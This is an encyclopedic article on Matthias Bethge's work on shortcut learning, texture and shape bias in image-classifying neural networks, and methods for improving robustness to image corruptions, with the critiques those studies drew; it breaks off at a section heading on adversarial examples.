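# Matthias Bethge on Shortcut Learning and the Robustness of Neural Networks

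## Matthias Bethge and the idea of shortcut learning

Matthias Bethge (born 1973) is professor of computational neuroscience and machine learning at the University of Tübingen in Germany. In much of its work on AI, his group studies why a neural network can match people on a standard test of image recognition but make mistakes on the same kind of picture after a small change, such as a new background or a little added noise. Bethge and his collaborators have developed an explanation called shortcut learning, in which the network learns a rule that gives right answers on the test but is not the rule the test's designers intended. For example, a network may label a photograph "cow" because there is grass in it, which works for most photographs of cows but fails for a cow on a beach.

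### Career and collaborators

Bethge moved from physics to neuroscience and then to machine learning. vision-research.eu's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a physics diploma at Göttingen in 1998, a doctorate at Bremen in 2003 on neural coding (how nerve cells represent information) and postdoctoral work at the Redwood Neuroscience Institute in California. In 2006 he won the first Bernstein Prize, a German government award for computational neuroscience. It paid for his research group at a Max Planck institute in Tübingen, and he has been a professor at the university there since October 2009.

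Bethge is founding director of the Tübingen AI Center, where Philipp Hennig joined him as a director in July 2026. He also co-initiated ELLIS, which began with an April 2018 open letter proposing a European laboratory for machine learning. Swiss Re's short profile, *Matthias Bethge*, lists him as an Amazon scholar and co-founder of the companies Deepart and Layer7 AI. Falling Walls' *Matthias Bethge* adds a third company, Maddox AI, which works on industrial quality control.

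Bethge's work continued to draw on neuroscience. His group's DeepGaze models predict where people will look in a picture, using features from networks trained to recognise objects. In *Engineering a Less Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Fabian Sinz, Bethge and three co-authors argued that studying brains could help machine learning researchers identify the built-in assumptions that let animals cope with unfamiliar conditions.

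Robert Geirhos, Felix Wichmann and Wieland Brendel are frequent co-authors of Bethge's. Geirhos is the first author of several of the main papers, and Academic Tree's *Matthias Bethge* lists him as one of Bethge's graduate students. Wichmann, a Tübingen vision scientist, brought in the methods of experimental psychology. Brendel joined Bethge's group as a postdoctoral researcher and later set up his own.

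### Stars and moons

A neural network starts training with random internal settings. A program feeds it training data (for image recognition, pictures with correct labels), compares each output with the label, and adjusts the settings slightly to bring the next output closer. After many rounds, the network implements a decision rule, a relationship between input and output. Nobody writes this rule down or can simply read it off a large network. In the 2010s, the usual network for images was the convolutional neural network (CNN), which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. It was usually trained on a 1,000-class version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

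Researchers normally check the rule by shuffling their data, training on one part and testing on the rest. This is an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test, because both parts come from the same distribution. An o.o.d. (out-of-distribution) test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data, such as sketches instead of photographs.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on i.i.d. tests but fails when conditions change in ways under which the intended rule would still work. Seven researchers in Tübingen and Toronto wrote the article. Geirhos and Claudio Michaelis started it. Bethge and Brendel reshaped its direction and, with Richard Zemel of Toronto, supervised the machine learning side.

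Its one experiment is deliberately small. The task is to tell a picture of a star from a picture of a moon. In the training pictures the stars always sit at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. At least three rules therefore solve the training data, and all three solve the i.i.d. test too, because its pictures follow the same pattern. Only a change to the pictures separates them:

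| Decision rule | i.i.d. test | Objects moved | Object sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the object? | passes | fails | passes |
| How many white pixels are there? | passes | passes | fails |
| What shape is it? | passes | passes | passes |

A standard three-layer network did very well on the i.i.d. pictures. Once the experimenters controlled for location, it did no better than random guessing, as a pure location rule would when either object can appear in any corner. People would normally classify the same pictures by shape. Geirhos and colleagues note that a CNN could not have used this shortcut, because its design works against using location, though it could still have relied on pixel counts.

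From this example they generalise to four sets of decision rules, each contained in the one before:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones. A network that answers "star" whenever it detects a white pixel is wrong about every moon.
2. Rules that solve the training data. Some of these work only on the pictures the network has already met, which is overfitting.
3. Rules that also solve the i.i.d. test. Location, pixel count and shape all belong here.
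4. Rules that also behave as intended on o.o.d. tests. In the example this leaves shape.

Shortcuts are rules that pass the i.i.d. test but fail the o.o.d. test. An ordinary held-out test exposes overfitting but not shortcuts, however many examples it contains. A rule can get a high average score by being roughly right on the inputs that are common in that distribution, even if it fails on rare ones such as cows on beaches.

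### The scanner and the rats

The same thing has happened with medical images. In 2018, Zech and colleagues reported that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospitals did noticeably worse on scans from new hospitals. Radiology technicians put a small metal token in the corner of each image, and its position varies between hospitals. The network had learned to identify the hospital with near-perfect accuracy, and since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, this was enough for a reasonable guess about the patient. Training did not discourage the network from using the token, because it carried information about the label in those data, but that information was missing at new hospitals.

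Geirhos and colleagues compare this to a story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze using subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This was odd, because rats have poor colour vision. They turned out to be smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared when the experimenters controlled for odour. The story is weak evidence, since its source is something Nicholas Rawlins told Wichmann in the early 1990s and confirmed by email in 2019. But comparative psychologists know the general problem well and call it unintended cue learning. *Unintended cue learning*, a companion piece from the same circle, uses it as the model for explaining why neural networks fail unexpectedly.

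Students do something similar when they learn a chapter by rote. Geirhos and colleagues report that, according to educational research, such surface learning helps on typical multiple-choice exams but fails on essay questions. A research field that rewards i.i.d. scores will go on producing networks that are good at i.i.d. tests, just as students who get good marks for memorising have no reason to study differently.

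### Where shortcuts come from

A neural network can learn a shortcut only if the data contain an opportunity for one. For example, most photographed cows stand on grass, so grass predicts the label "cow". Many such opportunities reflect real regularities in the world rather than mistakes in collecting the pictures. Some are easy to spot, while others are fine patterns almost invisible to people.

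Shortcut learning also needs a way of learning that exploits shortcuts. A classifier can use any feature that reliably separates the classes in the training data. To recognize a cow, it doesn't have to combine that feature with the others that define a cow. In extreme cases, researchers have found networks whose answer depended on a single predictive pixel. Geirhos and colleagues apply the same reasoning to networks that classify objects by surface texture and largely ignore shape. They also mention the blocking effect, in which an animal that has learned that a light flash predicts food may fail to learn a new signal that predicts it equally well.

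When several features are each sufficient for a task, the ones a network learns depend on its inductive bias, the assumptions that make some rules easier to learn than others. This bias comes from the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimiser. The CNN's difficulty with location shows the effect of architecture. Researchers have blocked particular shortcuts by altering the training data. The loss function measures the error during training, and the most common one for classification, cross-entropy, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the network's settings. The usual optimisers favour simple functions, and large learning rates (bigger adjustments at each step) favour simple patterns that many examples share.

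Geirhos and colleagues conclude that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution". On its own, this claim is close to circular, because the only evidence that a solution is easy may be that networks learn it. Later work has made it more testable. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes artificial data in which how well a feature predicts the label varies independently of its availability, which is roughly how easily a network can pick it up from the input. A network could rely on a more available feature even when another predicted the label better. In images, the background's size, colour and fineness of detail all affected how prone a model was to rely on it.

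*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) goes further, showing that a model can learn a shortcut even when the data contains a better feature. In its simplest setting, a linear model receives one feature that predicts the label perfectly and a shortcut that predicts it only most of the time but whose values are scaled up by a factor B. Standard training still produced a model that used the shortcut for the examples where it worked and overfitted to the rest. The final training loss was around one in a billion, so the optimiser had not got stuck at a poor solution.

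This happens because standard training tends towards the model with the widest margin, which is the distance from the dividing line to the closest training example. For a linear model with weights w and labels y of +1 or −1, the margin is the smallest value of y(w·x)/‖w‖ over all training examples x. A scaled-up feature changes the output a lot with only a small weight, so relying on it widens the margin for most examples. The model then overfits to the examples that the feature gets wrong. This result is about simple models and does not show how much of the trouble in large networks has the same cause, but it does show that adding a perfect cue to the data does not always stop a model from relying on an imperfect one.

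Geirhos and colleagues also doubt that simply adding more data would solve the problem, writing that shortcut opportunities are "by no means disappearing" when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude. If the new photographs come from the same sort of places as the old ones, most of the new cows will also be standing on grass. The argument is weaker when the larger dataset is also more varied, and later models trained on much larger datasets provided a test of the claim.

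### Testing for shortcuts

If i.i.d. tests cannot reveal shortcuts, o.o.d. tests have to become routine. Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good o.o.d. test. There must be a clear shift between the training data and the test data. The test must have a well-defined intended solution, which rules out training on photographs and testing on white noise, where no answer is right. And most current models must perform poorly on it. Because such tests are chosen for their difficulty, they are good at finding faults, but a low score is weak evidence of how often a model will fail in ordinary use. A test also stops qualifying once models have learned to pass it.

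Bethge and his colleagues borrow a rule from animal psychology to interpret results. Lloyd Morgan advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. Their version for machine learning is never to credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains the result. One practical way to apply the rule is to run the same test on a system that cannot have the ability. If a program can answer questions about a film without receiving the film as input, a good score on those questions is not evidence that another program understands films.

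Philosophers have objected that this kind of caution guards against only one error. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, accepts Morgan's rule as a guard against seeing human qualities where there are none, but argues that comparisons also need protection from the opposite error. Critics often measure neural networks against a flattering picture of human thought, as if people never took the easy way to a reward. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a related mistake they call mechanistic chauvinism, which is to treat any difference from the human method as proof that a model's method lacks generality. They give the example that a network that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person would do it that way, whereas one that has memorised a table of sums cannot.

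The definition of a shortcut is largely unaffected by this, because it depends on whether a rule still works under changed conditions. An unhuman procedure that adds any two numbers correctly is not a shortcut. It is harder to accommodate another of their points, that a model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In one comparison, people did better than language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompts, the models did as well as people or better. A failed o.o.d. test is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut, but confirming one takes a further experiment, such as controlling for the smell of the paint.

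### Intended by whom?

Geirhos and colleagues admit that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Nothing in the pictures of stars and moons makes shape the right answer. If someone wanted to sort them by position, location would be the intended rule, and a network that used shape would be taking a shortcut. Calling a rule a shortcut therefore assumes a purpose and some idea of which changes the rule should still work under.

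The best criticism of the concept comes from Bell and Wang (2024). For *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, they reviewed 287 papers to see what researchers mean by a "spurious" correlation, a term that many use more or less interchangeably with "shortcut". Only 12 papers used it in the statistical sense, to mean that the relationship is not causal. 126 papers objected that the correlation does not generalise, 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, 80 that it is harmful and 53 that a human would not use it, with some papers making several of these complaints. All four can be made about the pneumonia network, but one can apply without the others. For example, a token that happened to predict pneumonia at every hospital would generalise perfectly and still have nothing to do with lungs.

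Appealing to causation would not settle the matter. Bell and Wang point out that tidal range and the brightness of the night both vary with the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, yet one is useful for predicting the other and will remain so.

Their sharpest complaint is that researchers rarely state which conditions a rule is supposed to generalise to. No rule holds under all conceivable conditions, so without such a list every correlation would count as spurious. They cite Geirhos and colleagues' appeal to "real-world scenarios" as an example of this vagueness. A rule can pass on a test set from another city but fail on one from another continent.

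Geirhos and colleagues had already answered part of these objections in the 2020 article. On human-likeness, they write that matching the human rule is not always the aim, and that in medicine one may want to do better than people. They also insist that an o.o.d. test have a well-defined intended solution, which partly answers the objection about generalisation because whoever builds the test must commit to an answer. The general definition is still loose, and attempts to tighten it have not produced agreement. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, found that researchers mostly use these terms informally, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still reports no unified formal definition. This matters less in a single experiment, where the experimenters state which rule they intended and exactly what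 they changed in the pictures.

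## What image classifiers use to recognise objects: texture, local patches or shape

In the mid-2010s, the usual account was that CNNs recognise objects by their shape. On this account, early layers detect edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers combine the parts into a car. Bethge and his collaborators gathered evidence that a network can do well on ImageNet by using surface textures and other small details, without combining parts into a whole object. This would be a shortcut, because a texture such as fur is a good sign of a cat in photographs but is missing from a simple drawing of one. Other researchers have since disputed both the experiments and the conclusion.

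### Texture synthesis and style transfer

The main experiment depends on a method that Bethge's group developed for another purpose, which was to generate textures for vision research. Each filter in a CNN produces a feature map, a record of how strongly the filter responds at each position in the image. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, described a texture by how far these maps overlap. For filters i and j in the same layer, they computed

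Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ

where Fᵢₖ is the response of filter i at position k. The values for all pairs of filters form the layer's Gram matrix. Suppose one filter responds to dark stripes and another to orange. Their entry is large for a tiger's coat, where stripes and orange occur together, and small for a zebra standing beside an orange wall. Because the sum runs over all positions, it keeps no record of where in the picture the stripes were.

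To make a new texture, the program starts from random noise and passes it through VGG-19, a CNN trained on ImageNet. It compares the resulting Gram matrices with those of a source image and adjusts the pixels to reduce the squared differences, leaving the network unchanged. Matching only the lowest layer gave something close to noise, while matching several layers gave textures that were almost indistinguishable from the originals. When the source was a photograph of an object, the result kept the small details but lost their overall arrangement.

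Gatys and colleagues also tested how well the object in a picture can be identified from the Gram matrix alone. They trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrix of the network's last pooling layer. For 87.7% of ImageNet pictures, the right label was among the classifier's five best guesses (top-5 accuracy), compared with 88.6% for the full network. Discarding information about position therefore barely reduced accuracy. Shape may still matter, because a filter in a late layer responds to a large region of the picture and may itself detect a shape.

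Style transfer combines the content of one image with the style of another. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015), the same three researchers again started from noise, but minimised a weighted sum of two errors, α·L_content + β·L_style. The content error compares feature maps with those of a photograph position by position in one of the higher layers, so it preserves the arrangement of the scene. The style error compares Gram matrices with those of a painting in five layers. The researchers combined a photograph of the Tübingen riverfront with Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to produce an image of the riverfront in swirling brushstrokes. The ratio of α to β controls the balance between matching the photograph's content and matching the painting's style. Gatys and colleagues warned that content and style "cannot be completely disentangled", since there is usually no image that matches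 both perfectly.

### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Bethge, Wichmann and Brendel were the joint senior authors. The team collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 texture images, three per category. The animal textures were usually close-ups of skin or fur, and the bottle textures showed many bottles side by side. The team kept only source images that all four networks in the study recognised. They then made 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, using an object image as the content and a texture image as the style.

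Ten people classified these images in a dark cabin. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds (the main text says 300, the appendix 200), followed by a patch of noise to limit further visual processing. The viewer then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither cue and told people there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers gave the networks the same images and translated their 1,000 ImageNet labels into the 16 categories. They then calculated

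shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

leaving out answers that matched neither cue. People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16). When the experimenters told another group of people to ignore shape and answer by texture, they still gave many shape answers.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether the architecture caused the texture bias by building Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each picture has the style of a randomly chosen painting. Most of the shape remains, but the texture no longer predicts the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%. It reached 82.6% top-5 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, while a network trained on ordinary photographs scored 16.4% on the stylised ones. Training on both sets and then fine-tuning on ImageNet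 raised the score on an object detection test from 70.7 to 75.1 and slightly improved ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". Later critics sometimes attack a stronger claim than this, that CNNs are texture-biased by nature.

### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, asked how far a classifier can get with no information about arrangement at all. They changed a ResNet-50 by replacing most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, so that each unit in the top layer receives input from only a small square of the picture. The resulting network, a BagNet, works in three steps:

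1. It computes 2,048 features for each patch of q × q pixels.
2. A linear classifier turns these into a score for every class, which is the evidence from that patch.
3. The network averages the scores over all patches and converts the averages into probabilities.

A BagNet averages the evidence from each patch of an image, so rearranging the patches doesn't change the average as long as each patch stays whole. Five separate wheels would give more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle.

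On pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, Brendel and Bethge reported a top-5 accuracy of 80.5% with 17-pixel patches, about as good as AlexNet, and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches. They also built a version with 9-pixel patches. Geirhos and colleagues obtained slightly lower figures for the 17-pixel and 33-pixel networks, and also trained all three designs and an ordinary ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet | Top-5 accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet |
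|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |

The first column shows that models can classify most ImageNet images from small patches. They cannot do this for Stylized-ImageNet, as the second column shows, so stylizing the images does remove much of the local information.

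A BagNet's evidence is easy to trace, and some of it is clearly unintended. BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They recognised book jackets mainly by their text and confused them with T-shirts that had writing on them.

It is harder to show that ordinary networks work the same way. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4% on pictures scrambled by texture synthesis, which people find much harder to recognise. The test favours VGG-16, because the scrambling preserves features taken from the same family of networks. Brendel and Bethge also masked separate parts of a picture one at a time and then together. In VGG-16, the separate effects of masking parts more than about 30 pixels apart nearly added up to the effect of masking them together, as they do exactly in a BagNet. They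 added up less well in deeper networks such as ResNets, which suggests that those networks combine information over larger distances.

### Training data and augmentation

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for the cause of the bias. CNNs trained directly on images with conflicting shape and texture cues learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. This suggested that the bias came from ordinary ImageNet training, particularly data augmentation, the random alteration of training images.

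One standard change is to cut out a random part of the photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarge it. This often removes the outline of the object but leaves its texture. Cropping from the centre instead raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Adding colour distortion, blur and noise, using less severe crops and training for longer raised it to 62.2%. This network recognised 30.5% of sketches correctly, compared with 22.4% before, but its accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

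The training objective mattered less. A network trained to tell how far a picture had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, compared with 21.9% for one trained on labels. SimCLR, which learns to match altered copies of the same picture, reached 37.0%, but training on labels with the same alterations reached 40.4%. Replacing convolution with attention, a mechanism that weights parts of the input according to their content, made little difference. Hermann and colleagues therefore support the 2018 conclusion that training produces the bias, but they also show that the bias depends on how programs crop and alter the photographs as well as on the photographs themselves.

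### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict images. The supposed texture cue also carries colour and pieces of shape. It fills the background as well as the object, so a network gets more evidence of texture than of shape. The icons that people clicked to answer were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

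In the original study, the researchers partly tested the objection about the background with a control experiment that put the texture only inside the object's silhouette. The CNNs' texture bias became less pronounced, which fits the objection, but the researchers found this control hard to interpret because its images did not separate the cues clearly. The control in which people tried to answer by texture suggests that the icons do not fully explain the human result, although those people used the same icons.

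Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a different test, in which they weakened one cue and measured how much accuracy remained. They showed 800 pictures to 20 people and to a range of networks. A smoothing filter reduced texture, greyscale removed colour, and cutting the picture into tiles and shuffling them disrupted shape. People answered by choosing from a list of names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals:

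| Cue reduced | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Global shape (9 tiles) | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Local shape (36 tiles) | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

CLIP is trained to match images with captions, and the version here is a transformer, not a CNN. Burgert and colleagues conclude from the figures for the basic ResNet-50 that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and that better training can reduce this reliance.

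The comparison between 80% and 28% is weaker than it looks, because the treatments were not equally strong. In the paper's own measurements, a smoothing filter almost identical to the one used left about half of the texture in place, whereas shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds straight edges between tiles that were not in the original photographs. Comparing people and networks on the same altered pictures is safer, and there the basic ResNet-50 lost more than people did in every row, including the one for texture.

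### Problems with the ratio

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, agree that style transfer mixes the cues, and add that it gives no control over their relative strength. In one image, an elephant texture makes a keyboard's shape unrecognisable. When the researchers asked people to name the cues, agreement between viewers was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

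They also criticise the formula for shape bias. A network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%. So does a network that gets 80% and 20%, although it is ten times as accurate on each cue. A network's score can therefore rise just because it has become worse at recognising texture. This is a problem in practice. When Kim and colleagues allowed all ImageNet labels, CNNs on average gave the shape label for 4% of the cue-conflict images and the texture label for 21%, so most answers matched neither cue. Restricting the labels to a few categories hides this by turning a network's second or third guess into its answer.

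Their replacement uses 6,000 new images from 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture. For each cue they average 1/r, where r is the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking, so a correct first guess counts as 1 and a correct second guess as ½. They report the two sensitivities separately and as a ratio. On this test a ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

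This result is compatible with the earlier one because the new images present each cue on its own. The value of 0.49 means that the network recognised the shape images and the texture images about equally well. It does not measure which cue the network would rely on if both were present, and it depends on which categories the researchers picked. Kim and colleagues also criticise Burgert and colleagues' work for not fully accounting for fine texture cues.

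### Preference, reliance and sufficiency

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three quantities as one. Cue-conflict images measure preference, which is the cue that decides the answer when two cues conflict. The filtering and shuffling experiments measure reliance, which is how much accuracy falls when a cue is missing. BagNets measure sufficiency, which is how well a classifier can do with one cue alone.

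When shape and texture conflicted, people chose shape about 96% of the time, yet they kept 97% of their accuracy when the experimenters cut a picture into nine tiles and shuffled them. People therefore prefer shape to texture but can manage without the overall arrangement when the pieces are large enough to recognise.

The same distinction helps to explain why BagNets do so well even though a ResNet-50's accuracy collapses when images are cut into 36 tiles and shuffled. A BagNet is restricted to patches during training, so it has to learn to classify images from them. An ordinary ResNet-50 has no such restriction and may come to depend on larger structures, even if smaller ones would have been enough for most images.

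Shuffling the 36 tiles also breaks up patches. Each tile is about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch barely fits inside one. Only about 2% of all possible 33-pixel patches avoid crossing a seam, compared with about two-thirds of 9-pixel patches. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches might therefore do badly on these pictures even though it ignores how the patches are arranged. The network's collapse shows that it needs intact detail at roughly this scale or larger, but not whether that detail is texture or shape.

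Part of the dispute is about what counts as texture. A patch 33 pixels wide can contain an eye or a beak, which Burgert and colleagues would call local shape. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region with the same statistics throughout, and they explicitly allow it to contain small shapes, as in their picture of many bottles. By that definition, a network could depend on local shape and still count as texture-biased.

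The best-supported result is that small patches contain enough information to label most ImageNet photographs, so a network can score well on ImageNet without learning an object's overall shape. There is also strong evidence that training can change which cues a network uses, since all these studies found large effects of training. Older CNNs probably did choose texture more often than people did, but the exact percentages depend on how the researchers made the images. The broader claim that CNNs recognise objects by texture and hardly use shape no longer holds.

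### Looking inside the network

Examining a network's internal units is not enough to show whether it relies on shape or texture, because the units can carry information that does not determine the network's answer. Hermann and colleagues found that a simple classifier could read the shape category from AlexNet's convolutional layers with 77.9% accuracy and the texture category with 65.6%, even though AlexNet's own answers favoured texture.

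Another approach is feature visualisation, which starts from noise and changes the pixels until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, with Bethge as a joint senior author, asked people to use example images to predict which of two photographs would excite a unit. People were right 82% of the time with these synthetic images and 92% with real photographs that excited the unit. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), which Bethge co-supervised, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues asked people to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph. Accuracy was 68% with visualisations, 66–67% with alternatives such as photographs, and 60% with no examples.

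Bethge was not an author of the two later studies. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected over 130,000 responses on nine models and found none whose units were easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, compared the units activated by a visualisation of a class with those activated by photographs of that class. Through the first two-thirds of a network's layers, the two were no more similar than photographs of different classes were. They also proved that knowing which inputs produce a unit's highest and lowest responses is generally not enough to predict its response to other inputs. They recommend using visualisations to explore ideas about a network and other methods to confirm them.

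## Why accuracy falls on unfamiliar images and what raises it

Image classifiers that do well on clear photographs often fail on drawings and on noisy or blurred pictures. Bethge's group and its collaborators compared this drop in accuracy with human performance and found ways to reduce it without new labels. They later tested whether much larger training sets remove it.

### Training on one kind of noise

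*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with CNNs on twelve kinds of altered image, including blur, low contrast, rotation and noise. Bethge and Wichmann were joint senior authors. As in the cue-conflict experiment, people saw each picture briefly and chose one of 16 categories. They completed 82,880 trials in total. Three networks trained on ordinary photographs matched people on small colour changes but did worse on everything else. Under strong noise, one of them, ResNet-152, classified almost every picture as a bottle.

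The researchers then trained new networks on the altered images. A network trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion but often did no better on others. The clearest example involves uniform noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people. Networks trained on eight distortions, including one of these two, got only 11–14% of pictures right when tested on the other. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on the noise being tested scored above 70%. The architecture could therefore learn to handle either kind of noise, but training on one barely helped with the other.

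### ImageNet-C

Most later work used ImageNet-C, a test that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 common corruptions, such as snow, motion blur and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images at five levels of severity. The usual score is the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption, researchers divide the model's total error over the five levels by AlexNet's, then average the 15 ratios. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, so it makes roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet. Its accuracy is 39.2% on the corrupted images and 76.1% on the clean ones.

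On this test, noise training worked better than the 2018 results had suggested. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak, Schott and colleagues added Gaussian noise of a carefully chosen strength to half of the training images, and ResNet-50's accuracy on corruptions other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. They point out that the 2018 experiments had used much stronger noise. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues ran a related test on object detectors, which must locate objects as well as name them. Corruption cut performance to 30–60% of its original level, and adding stylised training images recovered part of the loss.

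### Re-estimating means and variances

Batch normalisation is a step in most CNNs that rescales each feature map. During training, the network stores the mean μ and variance σ² of each map's values. When the trained network is used, it subtracts μ from each value and divides by σ, so the next layer receives numbers centred on zero with a standard spread. Fog or blur in an image changes the values, so the stored mean and variance no longer fit them.

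Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recalculated both numbers from the corrupted images. This needs no labels and leaves the network's weights alone. Because a few images give unreliable estimates, they mixed the new statistics (t) with the stored ones (s):

μ = N/(N+n) · μₛ + n/(N+n) · μₜ

σ² = N/(N+n) · σₛ² + n/(N+n) · σₜ²

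Here n is the number of new images, and N sets the weight of the stored statistics, which are treated as if they came from N images.

For example, suppose a feature map had mean 2 and variance 4 in training, but has mean 1 and variance 1 on 24 foggy pictures. With N = 8, the training statistics get a quarter of the weight, so the mixed mean is 1.25 and the mixed variance is 1.75. A response of 2 is one standard deviation above the mean for the foggy pictures. Normalizing it with the training statistics gives (2 − 2)/2 = 0, so the next layer receives it as an average response. Normalizing it with the mixed statistics gives (2 − 1.25)/√1.75 ≈ 0.57.

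Adapting to a single image lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 71.4%. Adapting to eight images lowered it to 65.0%, and adapting to all the images with the same corruption lowered it to 62.2%. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently found the same effect in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, where accuracy rose from 39.2% to 48.7%.

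Schneider and colleagues conclude from the size of the gain that the useful features are still present in the corrupted images, since rescaling could not have helped a network that relied on details fog destroys. The method made almost no difference when they shuffled different corruptions together, because no single mean and variance fitted them all. It also failed on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because ResNet-50 gets them wrong. The error stayed above 99%, which the researchers attribute to the features the network had learned to use.

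### Learning from its own predictions

Self-learning goes further by changing some of the network's weights. For large datasets, *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) recommends a version in which the network labels the new images itself, then trains on them as if those labels were correct. This training usually adjusts only the scale and shift that follow each batch normalisation step.

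Some of the labels are wrong, and the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p, gives them a lot of influence. Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the label, and the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. Rusak and colleagues used (1 − p^q)/q instead, with q between 0 and 1. This loss can never exceed 1/q, so no single bad label can dominate. The table gives the mCE on ImageNet-C, where lower is better:

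| Network | No adaptation | New means and variances | Self-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 62.2% | 50.5% |
| ResNeXt-101, ImageNet only | 66.6% | 56.8% | 43.2% |
| ResNeXt-101, first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images | 51.7% | 51.8% | 40.9% |

In the last row, re-estimating the statistics did not help, perhaps because such varied training data had already removed that part of the problem. Self-learning still helped, but it cannot do so when nearly all the initial predictions are wrong. On ImageNet-A, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy only from 0% to chance level.

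Both methods work best with a batch of images that share the same problem, such as the many images from a car's camera in a sandstorm or from a hospital's new scanner. But people can recognise objects through falling confetti even if they have never seen it before, as the 2018 study noted, and these methods do not explain how.

### Adversarial examples and excessive invariance

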